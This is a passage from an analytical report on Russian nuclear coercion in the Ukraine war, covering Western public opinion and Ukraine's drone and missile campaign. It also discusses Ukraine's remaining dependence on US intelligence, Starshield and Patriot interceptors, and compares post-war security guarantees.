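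Outside experts also saw intervention as the most dangerous step. SWP's *Russia’s Nuclear Threats in the War against Ukraine* judged in April 2022 that Russia was unlikely to use nuclear weapons as long as NATO did not intervene directly and the regime did not feel its existence was at stake. NATO's restraint could therefore have been sensible even if most of Putin's threats were empty.

### Proposals to send troops after all

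Germany, Britain and Poland rejected the idea of sending troops to Ukraine the day after Macron refused to rule it out in February 2024. Peskov warned of war with NATO on the day they rejected it, but Putin's own warning of a nuclear conflict came later, on 29 February. As with the no-fly zone, most of Ukraine's backers refused before Putin threatened them.

In early May Macron became more specific, saying the question of Western troops would arise if Russia broke through the front and Ukraine asked for help. Lithuania's prime minister, Ingrida Šimonytė, said her parliament had authorised her to send soldiers to train Ukrainians inside Ukraine, but that Kyiv had not requested them. On 6 May Russia announced its tactical nuclear exercise, which Peskov linked to Western talk of putting NATO soldiers in front of Russian ones.

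Macron and Šimonytė did not withdraw the proposal, but neither sent combat troops. Macron's first condition, a Russian breakthrough, was never met, so the exercise may have deterred nothing, or it may have discouraged more hesitant governments from joining him.

Since 2025, Britain and France have planned a force that would deploy to Ukraine only after a ceasefire. Putin has responded by calling foreign troops legitimate targets. This threat is more believable than one of nuclear war because Russia could carry it out with the missiles it already fires at Ukraine every week.

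### How voters reacted

In a democracy, a nuclear threat can also work indirectly, by frightening voters, who then make it harder for their government to send weapons. Wucherpfennig and colleagues found evidence of this in a large survey of the German public. Large shares of respondents considered Russia's nuclear threats credible, and the more credible people found them, the less they supported sending Ukraine modern weapons.

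Experimental treatments largely failed to change how respondents saw the threat, which makes it harder to establish cause and effect. Fear of nuclear war may lead Germans to oppose arms deliveries, but those who oppose deliveries for other reasons may also be more likely to believe that deliveries will lead to nuclear war.

A second study avoids this problem by telling people how large the nuclear risk is. *Examining public support for Ukraine's defense against autocratic aggression* (Rudolph, Haggerty and Thurner, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment with 10,011 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Italy. Each person chose four times between two strategies for supporting Ukraine. The strategies differed in nine features, including casualties, the cost of aid and the risk of a nuclear strike. The table shows how much less often people chose a strategy when one of these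 features changed from its most favourable level to its least favourable.

| Unfavourable feature of the strategy | Fall in the probability of choosing it |
|---|---|
| Extensive territorial concessions by Ukraine | 11 percentage points |
| Russian influence over Ukraine's government | 11 points |
| Many Ukrainian civilian deaths | 10 points |
| A 10 per cent risk of a nuclear strike | 9 points |
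| Many Ukrainian military deaths | 8 points |
| Military and economic aid costing 0.6 per cent of GDP | 5.1 points |

So voters in these countries cared almost as much about a 10 per cent nuclear risk as about Ukraine losing land, and considerably more than about the cost of aid. But 10 per cent is a high estimate of the risk for most of the war, and people who believed it was much smaller would presumably give it less weight. The experiment shows how voters react to a stated risk, while Wucherpfennig and colleagues come closer to measuring whether voters believe Putin.

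Living in a country with its own nuclear weapons did not make people noticeably calmer about nuclear risk. British respondents chose strategies with no nuclear risk 56 per cent of the time and those with a moderate risk only 44 per cent of the time. Germans chose the no-risk strategies 52 per cent of the time. The differences are small, but they suggest that Britain was not more willing to send long-range missiles because its public worried less about nuclear war.

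Rudolph and colleagues also asked each person to rate one of six kinds of support on a seven-point scale. Ground troops scored lowest, at 3.0, and stricter sanctions highest, at 4.7. People rated air defences more favourably when tanks and combat aircraft were added. They thought the addition raised the danger of escalation by 0.3 points but improved Ukraine's chances of winning by 0.47. They expected ground troops to raise the danger by 0.78 points and improve Ukraine's chances by only 0.28. Even the most pro-Western quarter of respondents gave ground troops just 3.2.

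These averages hide a deep political division. The most pro-Western quarter wanted Ukraine to keep its territory and saw little danger of escalation in any kind of aid except troops. The most anti-Western quarter hardly cared how much land Ukraine lost, and thought offensive weapons would lead to escalation without helping Ukraine win. A Russian threat therefore gives the second group another argument for what it already wants. The threat may still affect policy if a government depends on those voters or fears losing them to another party.

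Some Germans became more supportive of nuclear deterrence in response to the threats. War on the Rocks reported that just under 40 per cent thought the American nuclear weapons in Germany contributed to deterrence in 2020, and about 60 per cent did in 2022. GPPi's *Germany Is Rethinking Everything Nuclear* (2025) reports that only 14 per cent of Germans favoured having nuclear weapons on German soil in mid-2021, but a year later 52 per cent wanted to keep the American ones or increase their number. The two surveys asked different questions, so the real shift may have been smaller. Support for removing the weapons also recovered somewhat in 2023.

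*Permissive Dissensus*, an article on Germany's nuclear policy, argues that Russia's threats strengthened the case for nuclear deterrence there and temporarily weakened advocates of disarmament. Soon after the invasion, the German government decided to buy American F-35 fighters, which can carry the American nuclear bombs stored in Germany. The threats helped to keep American nuclear weapons in Europe, although Putin had wanted fewer of them there.

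The threats also did not turn most Germans against helping Ukraine. The Loop's *How do French and German voters view arms exports?* notes that after the invasion a majority came to favour sending even heavy weapons. Public fear can therefore explain only part of Scholz's hesitation. A voter who fears Russia may also want American bombs in Germany but no German missiles in Ukraine, seeing both positions as ways to stay safe.

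### NATO deterred Russia too

On 12 March 2022 Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said convoys carrying weapons to Ukraine were legitimate targets. The next day Russian missiles hit a Ukrainian military training centre at Yavoriv, about 20 km from the Polish border, and killed dozens of people. Across the border, Western aircraft were unloading arms for Ukraine at Rzeszów airport. Russia did not strike Rzeszów, although it had missiles that could reach it and a strong military reason to fire them.

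Russia attacked supplies once they had entered Ukraine but spared the depots in Poland, even though this badly hurt its own campaign. The clearest difference between the two targets was that Poland had an American security guarantee and Ukraine did not. Stein credits NATO's conventional forces with part of this restraint. Those forces may have been enough on their own, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from nuclear weapons.

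American officials seem to have trusted this deterrent. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, observed in December 2023 that they did not appear to believe the war could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons against a NATO state, although Biden had said that June that the risk of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons was "real". This confidence in the deterrent helped Ukraine's backers keep sending arms.

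NATO has been less successful at deterring attacks that Russia can deny. In November 2025 saboteurs blew up part of a Polish railway line that carries supplies to Ukraine. Poland's government blamed Russian intelligence, and Moscow denied involvement. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026), a statistical study whose abstract appears in National Affairs' *Credible Threats*, finds that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely than others to fight each other indirectly. Both sides have behaved much as this finding suggests, since arming Ukraine is also an indirect way of fighting Russia.

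Polish supply bases depend heavily on the United States for protection. The Modern Diplomacy commentary *Do not Forget that the War in Ukraine is under Overlapping Nuclear* (2026) argues that NATO has become more dependent on the British and French nuclear forces. Britain and France have far fewer warheads than Russia, but more than enough to destroy its largest cities. It is less certain whether they would risk their own cities to defend a depot in Poland, and Putin has not tested this with an open attack.

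### The dispute over nuclear coercion

Political scientists disagreed about the usefulness of nuclear threats long before 2022. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons help to deter attacks but rarely help to compel other states to meet demands. A state fighting for its survival might well use them, so others hesitate to invade it. But using one to enforce a demand for a neighbour's land would have enormous consequences for the state that used it, and the neighbour knows that the land is seldom worth that.

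Matthew Kroenig takes a more favourable view of nuclear threats in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). He starts from Schelling's account of brinkmanship as a contest of nerve and argues that the side with the larger arsenal would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept more risk and is more likely to prevail.

The war in Ukraine supports Sechser and Fuhrmann's main argument, because Russia could not compel a neighbour without nuclear weapons to surrender. NATO's decision not to intervene also fits their view that nuclear weapons can deter. That decision is a poor test of Kroenig's theory, since Russia and the United States have arsenals of similar size and neither has a clear advantage. But Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and still did not give in. Kroenig's defenders could reply that Ukraine was not facing Russia alone, because the United States had threatened severe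 consequences if Russia used a nuclear weapon.

In a draft paper, *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) argue that both camps have drawn unwarranted conclusions because most studies neglect selection. States know who has nuclear weapons, and many avoid a confrontation they expect to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten governments consider defying a nuclear power. Seven would back down if threatened, so they never begin. The nuclear power threatens the other three, and all three stand firm. A scholar who counts only threats would record three failures and no successes, although nuclear weapons had restrained seven of the ten governments.

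*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026) distinguishes between crises that a target could have avoided and threats that take it by surprise. If the target could have avoided the crisis, the size of the arsenals does not predict who will win, because both sides have already taken the arsenals into account. The outcome depends on how they signal once the crisis has begun. If the threat is a surprise, nuclear capabilities should matter more. Japan in 1945 fits the second case, since it had gone to war before anyone had an atomic bomb.

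Ukraine's patrons knew about Russia's nuclear arsenal when they decided to send weapons. Presumably they had already ruled out the steps that frightened them most, such as sending troops, and chosen those they were prepared to continue under threat. That would help explain why Russia's threats so rarely stopped deliveries that had already begun. It also means that a list of ignored warnings understates how much Russia's nuclear weapons restrained the patrons.

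Scholars disagree about whether Russia's nuclear threats in this war worked. Anna Clara Arndt, Liviu Horovitz and Michal Onderco called their 2023 article *Russia's Failed Nuclear Coercion Against Ukraine*. A Canadian policy brief from CIDP concludes that two Russian attempts at nuclear brinkmanship mostly failed because the allies responded firmly but without escalating. Giles argues that Western caution showed Russia that nuclear threats work, "no matter how implausible". These judgments are easier to reconcile when we know what each scholar counts as success.

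| Measure of success | Result by December 2026 | Judgment it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine surrenders or accepts annexation | It did neither | Failure |
| The patrons stop arming Ukraine | They kept sending weapons, and more powerful ones | Failure |
| Ukraine gets less, or gets it later, than it would have without the threats | Probably true of long-range missiles and strikes inside Russia | Success |
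| NATO's armies stay out of the war | They did, but Biden had ruled out American troops beforehand | Success for the arsenal, doubtful for the threats |

Giles sets a demanding standard for Western policy by asking whether Ukraine received enough support to win. Russia can therefore meet his definition of success without getting anything it openly demanded. "Failed coercion" better describes the result if the measure is what Russia asked of Ukraine. Both assessments can be true, and CSIS comes close to saying so. It thinks the signals may have deterred intervention and slowed aid, but finds that they neither stopped the gradual increase in aid nor enabled Russia to achieve its goals.

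Igor Desyatnikov's *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* divides the war into periods and argues that the threats constrained Biden but failed to intimidate Trump. But Trump refused to send Ukraine Tomahawk missiles in October 2025, reportedly after Putin talked him out of it, which suggests that Russian pressure still affected at least some of his decisions.

Even with better definitions, Giles and his critics could agree on every result in the table and still disagree about what Ukraine's patrons would have done if Putin had never mentioned nuclear weapons. If Biden would have been just as slow to send missiles without the threats, Giles is right that fear did harm but overstates how much of that harm Putin's threats caused.

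## How far has Ukraine freed itself from its patrons' fear of escalation?

By late 2026 Ukraine no longer needed a patron's consent for most of its long-range strikes, because it made the drones and missiles itself. But it still relied on the United States for satellite communications, warnings of incoming missiles and Patriot interceptors. Washington could therefore press Ukraine over matters that had little to do with nuclear war, such as the price of diesel, which was the main American complaint that autumn.

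### Why a home-made weapon is harder to veto

Ukraine's Western patrons have refused to deliver some missiles, ruled out certain targets for others and withheld the data needed to aim them. Ukrainian-made drones avoid the first two obstacles, since Kyiv needs nobody's permission to fire them at Moscow. A patron that objects to a target has to threaten to withhold something else Ukraine needs, which is often harsher than refusing a missile. For example, withholding warnings of incoming missiles in response to a refinery strike would put civilians in Kyiv at risk.

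Ukrainian-made weapons can also suit a cautious patron, because it can truthfully tell Russia that it did not supply them. American officials did this after Ukrainian drones hit Russia's early-warning radars in 2024.

Markic (2026) writes in *Ukraine's long-range stand-off capabilities* that early in the invasion, Ukraine's ability to strike far beyond the front depended almost entirely on decisions in Western capitals. Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha now says Ukrainian-made weapons account for up to 95 per cent of Ukraine's long-range strikes, according to Censor.NET's *Ukrainian weapons account for up to 95% of long-range strikes on enemy*.

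The share is lower for weapons of all kinds. Sybiha says Ukrainian products cover three-quarters of the military's needs, but Prime Minister Yuliia Svyrydenko said only that they made up more than half of the weapons in use (Censor.NET's *Ukraine already supplies its army with more than half*). She added that Ukrainian manufacturers received over 75 per cent of the money Ukraine spent on arms in 2025. That figure overstates Ukraine's self-sufficiency because it leaves out donated weapons, which Ukraine does not pay for.

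Foreign governments also pay for some Ukrainian-made weapons. In September 2025, the European Union announced €6 billion for drone production in Ukraine, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drones every day* (2026). The patrons could slow production by cutting such funding, but they could not stop Ukraine from launching the drones it already had.

### Ukraine's drones and missiles

One company, Fire Point, makes the drones used in about 60 per cent of Ukraine's deep strikes, according to its chief executive, Iryna Terekh (Rozouvan, 2026, *Fire Point's FP-1, FP-2, FP-5 UAVs used in near daily strikes*). Most of the figures below also come from Fire Point, so the ranges and payloads are best read as upper limits.

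| Weapon | Type | Range | Payload | Output or status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP-1 | One-way attack drone | Up to 2,700 km | Up to 60 kg, or 105 kg over 1,000 km | About 100 a day in June |
| FP-2 | One-way attack drone | Up to 700 km | Up to 200 kg | "Hundreds a day", together with the FP-1 |
| FP-5 Flamingo | Cruise missile | Up to 3,000 km | 1,150 kg | About 100 a month |
| FP-7 | Ballistic missile | About 300 km | Not stated | In development |
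| FP-9 | Ballistic missile | Up to 850 km | 800 kg | In development |

Fire Point's chief designer, Denys Shtilerman, claims the heavier payload for the FP-1 in United24 Media's *Ukraine is producing 200 long range strike drones a day*. Ukraine also makes 40 to 50 of its older Neptune cruise missiles a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report*.

Payload determines which targets a weapon can destroy. Markic follows the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann in calling warheads below 100 kg light and those above 200 kg heavy. A heavy warhead can bring down a railway bridge or penetrate a buried command bunker. Light warheads can damage fuel tanks, electrical substations and parts of a refinery, but usually only with repeated hits.

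Vakulenko (2026), an energy specialist at the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center, estimates in *Russian Oil Sector Battered but Not Broken by Ukrainian Air Attacks* that about 10 per cent of Ukraine's light FP-1 drones reach their targets. An FP-1 costs $55,000 to $75,000, according to a *Guardian* interview with Terekh summarised by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, so Ukraine spends roughly $550,000 to $750,000 for each one that gets through. A Flamingo costs about $600,000 and carries far more explosive, but Russia shoots down Flamingos too. *Flamingo, Neptune, and Sapsan* (Frontliner, 2026) reports that Russia claimed to have intercepted five of the six that Ukraine fired at an ammunition depot in February 2026. If that were typical, Ukraine would spend $3.6 million for each Flamingo that reached its target, about the price of an American Tomahawk. The Flamingo would still have the advantage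 of being available to Ukraine, since Trump refused to supply Tomahawks.

Ukraine has compensated for its losses by launching many more drones. Its monthly long-range launches rose from 110 in January 2024 to more than 7,000 in March 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda.

The Flamingo still depends partly on foreign governments. Shtilerman has acknowledged production bottlenecks, particularly in engine supply, and Fire Point planned to start mass-producing its own engines in October 2026. The company was also waiting for two Danish permits to open a rocket-fuel plant in Denmark (Channel 24's *Компанія Fire Point щодня виготовляє сотні далекобійних ударних дронів*). Russia is unlikely to fire missiles at a factory in a NATO country, but the Danish government can close it.

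### The campaign against Russian refineries

Ukraine attacks refineries to deprive Russian troops of fuel and the Russian state of oil revenue. At the height of the 2025 campaign, attacks and planned maintenance put 20 per cent of refining capacity out of action, but Russia restarted spare units. Business Day's *Russia using spare capacity to counter drone strikes* (2025) reports that refining volumes fell by only 3 per cent from January to October. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine cites only the loss of capacity, about 20 per cent, which makes the damage sound much greater than the fall in output.

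Ukraine paused the campaign in January 2026 and resumed it in mid-March, starting with oil ports. Over two weeks it hit 16 of the 54 storage tanks at Ust-Luga on the Baltic Sea, but severely damaged only five. Shipments from Russia's western ports halved for a time and then recovered. By late April Russia was exporting about 500,000 more barrels of crude oil a day by sea than it had averaged over the previous three years.

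Part of this increase was oil that Russia could no longer refine. Ukraine had turned to the refineries, attacking them 26 times in April and May, and daily refining fell by up to 13 per cent. Vakulenko notes that more drones were getting through and damaging complex units, which take longer to repair because some parts have to come from abroad. In June drones hit both main processing units at the Moscow refinery, despite the heavy air defences around the capital. The next month refining fell to its lowest level in more than two decades, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Refining Falls to 24-Year Low After Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2026).

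The heaviest attacks began in late October. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Halve Russian Oil Refining in November* cites two industry sources who estimated that refining had fallen by 45 per cent, from over 700,000 tonnes a day to about 400,000, with 15 of Russia's 35 major refineries disrupted or stopped. The research firm Rystad Energy's estimate was lower still, at 2.6 to 2.7 million barrels a day, roughly half the rate on 30 October (Hindustan Times' *Russia's oil refinery runs plunge to lowest in over two decades*). Both estimates rely on indirect evidence or unnamed sources, because Russia no longer publishes the data.

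Refining fell less in November than the headline figures suggest. Ukrainian strikes had eased in mid-October, so refinery output was unusually high at the end of that month. The November average was above 500,000 tonnes a day, only 5 to 10 per cent below September and October. The comparison with 2025 is more informative. Russia refined about 220 million tonnes in the first ten months of that year, or some 720,000 a day, so the November 2026 average was up to 30 per cent lower.

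By early December, only three large refineries, all in Siberia and the Far East, were still out of Ukraine's range, according to the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT. Petrol stations in some Russian regions were short of fuel, and some in St Petersburg were selling Egyptian petrol. But the refineries seem to have kept up petrol production by making less diesel, and Russia exported some of the crude it could not process. The campaign had made the war more expensive for Russia without persuading Putin to end it.

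### Why Washington objected

The United States objected to the refinery strikes mainly on economic and diplomatic grounds. The American war with Iran had driven up world fuel prices since February, and in September US diesel passed $6 a gallon for the first time. Trump blamed the fighting between Russia and Ukraine. On 14 September he announced that both countries had agreed to spare each other's energy sites, but Zelenskyy and the Kremlin said this was only a proposal (Tanno, Tarasova-Markina and Harvey, in *Trump says Ukraine and Russia agreed to stop targeting energy sites*). Two weeks later Trump said he had told Zelenskyy to "take it easy on the refineries."

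The strikes reduced the world's fuel supply, but the Iran war reduced it more. The Kyiv Independent's *Trump wants Zelensky to ease strikes on Russian refineries* cites a Ukrainian estimate that Persian Gulf exports fell by 152 million barrels from March to August and Russian exports by 68 million. Russia accounted for about 31 per cent of the combined fall.

American congressional elections were due on 3 November, and Cyprus Mail's *Zelenskiy* (2026) describes diesel prices as a political liability for Trump's party. On 9 October Trump announced an agreement with Putin to import Russian diesel. The next day he said Zelenskyy had "better damn well stop" the strikes and suggested that Ukraine replace him.

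American officials reportedly also threatened to stop sharing intelligence and to halt PURL, a programme through which European allies buy American weapons for Ukraine. UA.News' *The Great Political Game* (2026) says Witkoff and Kushner raised the intelligence threat at talks in Miami, and other officials telephoned Ukrainian commanders. An American representative denied making a direct threat, but Pavlo Palisa, a deputy head of Zelenskyy's office, confirmed receiving such calls. European Pravda reported that Zelenskyy confirmed on 14 October that the military had received threats about intelligence. He added that the United States had not carried them out.

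With these threats, the United States attempted compellence against the state it was arming. Trump declared an energy ceasefire on 11 October without confirmation from either side, and Ukraine stopped hitting refineries for two or three days. Russia kept attacking Ukraine's power grid, and on 14 October Zelenskyy ended the pause, saying "We're done" (Military Times' *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv* (2026)). Reuters reports that Ukrainian strikes eased for roughly two weeks in all, so American pressure may have had a further effect. But by late November Ukraine was launching its largest drone attacks of the war.

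### What stayed in foreign hands

Ukraine depended on the United States in several ways that home-made drones could not replace.

| Dependence | Who could cut it off | How soon Ukraine felt the effect | What Ukraine could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite communications | SpaceX, and possibly the US government | Immediately | Slower drones, and F-16s against Russian drones |
| Targeting data | US government | At the next strike that needed it | No full substitute |
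| Warnings of ballistic missiles | US government | During the next attack | Its own radars, which detected the missiles later |
| Patriot missiles | US government | As stocks ran down | Little until a new European system is ready |

### Starlink and Starshield

In September 2022, Elon Musk's fear of nuclear escalation stopped an attack with Ukrainian-made weapons. Ukraine sent sea drones carrying explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea. The drones relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, and lost their connection on the way. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote in 2023 that Musk had secretly ordered his engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it. Isaacson accepted this correction.

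In both accounts, Musk acted out of concern about escalation. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major escalation. According to Isaacson, the Russian ambassador had told Musk that an attack on Crimea would bring a nuclear response. Musk later added that American sanctions on Crimea prevented him from activating the service without Washington's approval, which would have been a reason to refuse even without a nuclear danger. Ukraine attacked the fleet at Sevastopol with sea drones the following month, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

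The 2026 restrictions affected Starshield, SpaceX's military service. By 14 October, Ukrainian officials had confirmed that SpaceX had limited it without notice, and drones were losing their connection above about 161 km/h. Zelenskyy reported in November that the limit was again in force along the front and over occupied territory. In a statement reproduced by BNT, he said an investigation by Ukraine's military had found systematic speed limits rather than random errors, but that the military was still trying to establish the circumstances.

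Because of restrictions on Starshield, Ukrainian interceptor drones could no longer fly fast enough under remote control to catch Russia's jet-powered drones. Zelenskyy said in late November that Ukraine still intercepted about 70 per cent of Russia's fastest drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *Starshield restrictions still hampering Ukraine's drone defenses, Zelensky tells BBC*. F-16s could shoot down some of the rest, but Ukraine was also asking its patrons for F-16 ammunition. The restrictions also hampered Ukraine's mid-range strike drones. Ukraine's campaign against refineries grew in the same weeks, which suggests that its long-range drones relied much less on Starshield.

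Nobody has publicly established who imposed the limits or why. Trump denied ordering any. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said Starshield was more under government control, but Zelenskyy said the limits appeared to come from SpaceX (Associated Press' *Zelenskyy Says Starshield Restrictions Threaten Ukraine's Energy Defenses Ahead of Winter* (2026)). He later said SpaceX and the government each referred him to the other. He also worried that someone in America was treating occupied land as no longer Ukrainian (Report's *Ukraine again records Starshield speed limits in occupied territories, hindering drone interception* (2026)). Fear of escalation would be an odd reason to make it harder to shoot down Russian drones over Ukraine, although it could explain a limit on strike drones.

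### Intelligence

The United States openly suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed that Trump had ordered the pause, along with one in military aid, and linked it to peace negotiations (iefimerida's *CIA*). According to Mediafax's *SUA amenință Ucraina cu suspendarea informațiilor militare și a livrărilor de arme*, the pause followed an angry White House meeting between Trump and Zelenskyy and ended after Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. The pause was therefore meant to influence negotiations.

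Some Ukrainian units had noticed a change earlier. *The Washington Post*, as summarised by the Greek site Liberal.gr, reported that at least one HIMARS team had gone a month without coordinates for targets more than about 64 km behind the front. Ukraine still had launchers but could not use them fully, and its drone crews later had a similar problem with drones that flew too slowly.

In October 2026 Ukraine lost the warnings that American sensors provide when Russia launches ballistic missiles. On the evening of 12 October, five missiles hit Kyiv before the sirens sounded, killing two people. The Ukrainian air force said its own radars had detected the missiles only during the attack. A missile warning is useful for only a few minutes, so the interruption affected people in Kyiv immediately.

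Zelenskyy said in an interview aired by an American broadcaster on 18 October that the United States had paused intelligence-sharing with Ukraine and then "de-blocked" it (*US resumes intelligence-sharing with Ukraine after pause, Zelensky says* (2026)). That night Russia fired 16 ballistic missiles at Kyiv and the surrounding region, and Ukraine again received no early warning. It was the third such attack in a week. Ukraine's air force did receive data before the second wave, according to Fakti.bg's *Marco Rubio*.

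Rubio said there had been "no pause" in intelligence sharing and blamed an earlier failure on a software fault in Ukraine's warning system, which the US military's European Command was trying to fix. He did not say whether the same fault had affected the latest attack. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, and the European Commission had also said that sharing continued (tv3.lt's *JAV pareigūnas prabilo apie žvalgybos duomenų perdavimą Ukrainai*). Witkoff and Kushner later told senators that the United States had never stopped sharing intelligence. Infokava reports that they were referring to the period since Witkoff took over negotiations with Ukraine in November 2025.

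Drozdiak, McBride and Krasnolutska report in *Ukraine suspects US restricting intelligence sharing on Russian Attacks* that some Ukrainian officials suspected Washington of intermittently restricting its intelligence. The officials had received no explanation and did not know whether the weather or a technical problem was to blame. They had good reason for suspicion, since the failures came within days of the reported threats and Trump had already suspended intelligence sharing once. But Ukraine's air force initially blamed the first failure on a technical fault on its partners' side. A recurring fault would also explain why data arrived for one wave of missiles and not for another. The public evidence does not settle whether anyone ordered the interruptions. Even if they were accidental, they showed Ukraine how much it would suffer if Washington carried out its threat.

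### Air-defence missiles

Ukraine makes about 1,500 interceptor drones a day, but these are for use against other drones. It relies chiefly on American Patriots to stop ballistic missiles. Russia fired 94 ballistic missiles in June 2026 and averaged 78 a month in the first half of the year, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation. At that average, Russia would fire 936 a year. Terekh puts world production of PAC-3, the main Patriot interceptor for ballistic missiles, at 600 to 700 a year. Ukraine would therefore run short even if it received every one and never missed.

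The war in the Middle East made the shortage worse. Terekh said the fighting had used up about a year's production in two weeks, and Zelenskyy complained that Washington was giving the region priority over Ukraine. In October he also accused the United States of delaying missiles that Europeans had bought for Ukraine through PURL. *The Washington Post* reported that the administration had not approved a shipment. Rubio conceded that a shipment might not have arrived, but said nobody had given a political order to harm Ukraine (Lidovky.cz's *Ukrajině nic neupíráme, Trump je z obvinění frustrovaný, řekl Rubio*). The shortage may explain the delay, but it would also make a deliberate delay easy to disguise.

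Ukraine and its European partners are developing a substitute called Freyja. It combines a Ukrainian interceptor based on the FP-7 with radars and other components from European manufacturers, according to UNN's *Fire Point is scaling up production of Flamingo missiles*. Freyja would reduce Ukraine's dependence on the United States but create a new one on European suppliers. Ukraine hoped to present a prototype in the first half of 2027, too late for the winter that was just beginning.

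## What could protect a non-nuclear state better than the 1994 assurances did?

The Budapest Memorandum obliged nobody to fight for Ukraine or arm it, and Russia could block both of its remedies. A better arrangement would have to correct both faults, and none of the proposals under negotiation in early December 2026 clearly did. Five questions help to compare them:

- Trigger: what event brings the promise into force?
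- Duty: what must the patron then do?
- Decision: who judges whether the event has happened and how to respond?
- Forces: what troops or weapons are in place before an attack?
- Blocking: what can the aggressor prevent, whether by a veto, a refusal or a threat?

### Article 5 and the agreements of 2024

Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty is the usual standard for a security guarantee. Under it, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America "shall be considered an attack against them all". Each of the others must then assist the victim with "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". A member may choose to help without fighting, as Meduza's *Putin is reportedly open to Article 5-style security guarantees for Ukraine* explains. European governments wanted an unconditional promise of military aid when they negotiated the treaty in the late 1940s, but Washington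 refused. NATO has invoked the article only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The help included air surveillance, intelligence and a naval presence in the Mediterranean, according to Fakti.bg's *Putin agrees Ukraine could receive guarantees like those of NATO*.

A guarantee that copied only the wording of NATO's Article 5 would be much weaker than the original and would not deter Russia much. Valerii Chalyi, a former Ukrainian ambassador to Washington quoted by the Ukrainian site ForUA, thinks Article 5 is credible because parliaments have ratified it, the allies plan and train together, some of them keep troops on each other's soil, and American nuclear weapons protect them.

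In 2024 Ukraine signed bilateral security agreements with Britain, the United States and more than 20 other partners. The British and American agreements provide for consultations within 24 hours of a new Russian attack, whereas the Budapest Memorandum set no deadline. They also mention weapons and sanctions, and Russia is not a party to them. But they include no promise of troops, and either side can end the American agreement with six months' notice. Biden did not submit it to the Senate, and it did not prevent Trump from suspending aid and intelligence sharing in March 2025.

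The table applies the five questions to these arrangements and to the main proposals of 2025 and 2026. The entries for the proposals are based on press reports because no government had published a final text.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Duty | Who decides | Forces in place | What Russia can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 assurances | A dispute over the promises, or aggression involving nuclear weapons | Consult, or seek Security Council action | Each signatory, then the Council | None | Consultation, by staying away, and Council action, by veto |
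| NATO's Article 5 | Armed attack on a member | Assist, possibly with force | Each member | Allied troops in many front-line states | Nothing in the treaty, though it can threaten members |
| Bilateral agreements of 2024 | New Russian attack | Consult within 24 hours and provide support, but not troops | Each partner | None required | Nothing in the text |
| Article 5-style guarantees | Probably a new Russian attack | Unsettled | Unsettled | No American troops or bases | The whole arrangement, if its consent is needed |
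| European troops | Unsettled, but an attack would probably hit the troops themselves | Unsettled | Governments that send them | Yes, after a ceasefire | Deployment, by refusing a ceasefire |
| Sanctions that return automatically | Russian troops massing for an invasion | Restore the sanctions | Unsettled | None needed | Little, if the return is truly automatic |
| Forces flown in after an attack | New Russian offensive | Send NATO forces at once | Probably the governments sending them | None | Their arrival, by striking airfields or threatening escalation |

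The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a useful precedent for automatic sanctions, because it restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto therefore could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in 2025, and Russia could not stop them. A similar clause would deprive Russia of its strongest legal defence, its veto over UN sanctions. But Russia invaded in 2022 even though Western governments had threatened severe sanctions, so sanctions could support a military guarantee but hardly replace one. Someone would also have to decide whether Russian troops near the border were preparing an invasion or merely exercising, as Moscow claimed in early 2022.

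### Must Russia agree?

Russia has repeatedly sought control over any promise to defend Ukraine. In peace talks in the spring of 2022, its negotiators proposed that Russia be one of Ukraine's guarantors. They also proposed that the guarantors act only by unanimous agreement, which would have let Russia veto the response if it attacked again.

After the Alaska summit in August 2025, Witkoff said Russia had accepted that the United States could offer Ukraine protection like NATO's Article 5. Lavrov soon insisted that Russia must have a say in any guarantees. An American peace plan that November promised Ukraine "reliable security guarantees" but would also have limited the Ukrainian army to 600,000 soldiers and kept NATO troops out of the country. By the end of the year, Zelenskyy said the United States had offered guarantees for 15 years, and he was asking for as many as 50.

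In early 2026 Zelensky signed a declaration of intent with Macron and Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, to deploy a multinational force after the war. Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026) reports that the governments had still not settled which of them would send troops, what those troops could do, or how they would respond if Russia broke a ceasefire. It also reports that American negotiators have privately ruled out sending American troops. On 9 November Secretary of State Rubio said that any guarantees would have to be acceptable to Russia.

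Rubio's condition would let Russia reject any guarantee strong enough to stop it. A Russian government that planned another invasion would accept only promises it expected the guarantors to break. One that had given up on conquest might accept a credible guarantee in return for an end to sanctions. Russia's consent therefore would not prove that a guarantee was worthless, but Ukraine could not tell from that consent which kind of government it was dealing with.

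### The talks of November and December 2026

Russian and Ukrainian delegations met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November for their first direct talks in nine months. AP's *US envoys meet with Putin in Moscow on Ukraine talks* reports that they agreed to exchange a large number of prisoners but made no other breakthrough. European security advisers attended only on the sidelines.

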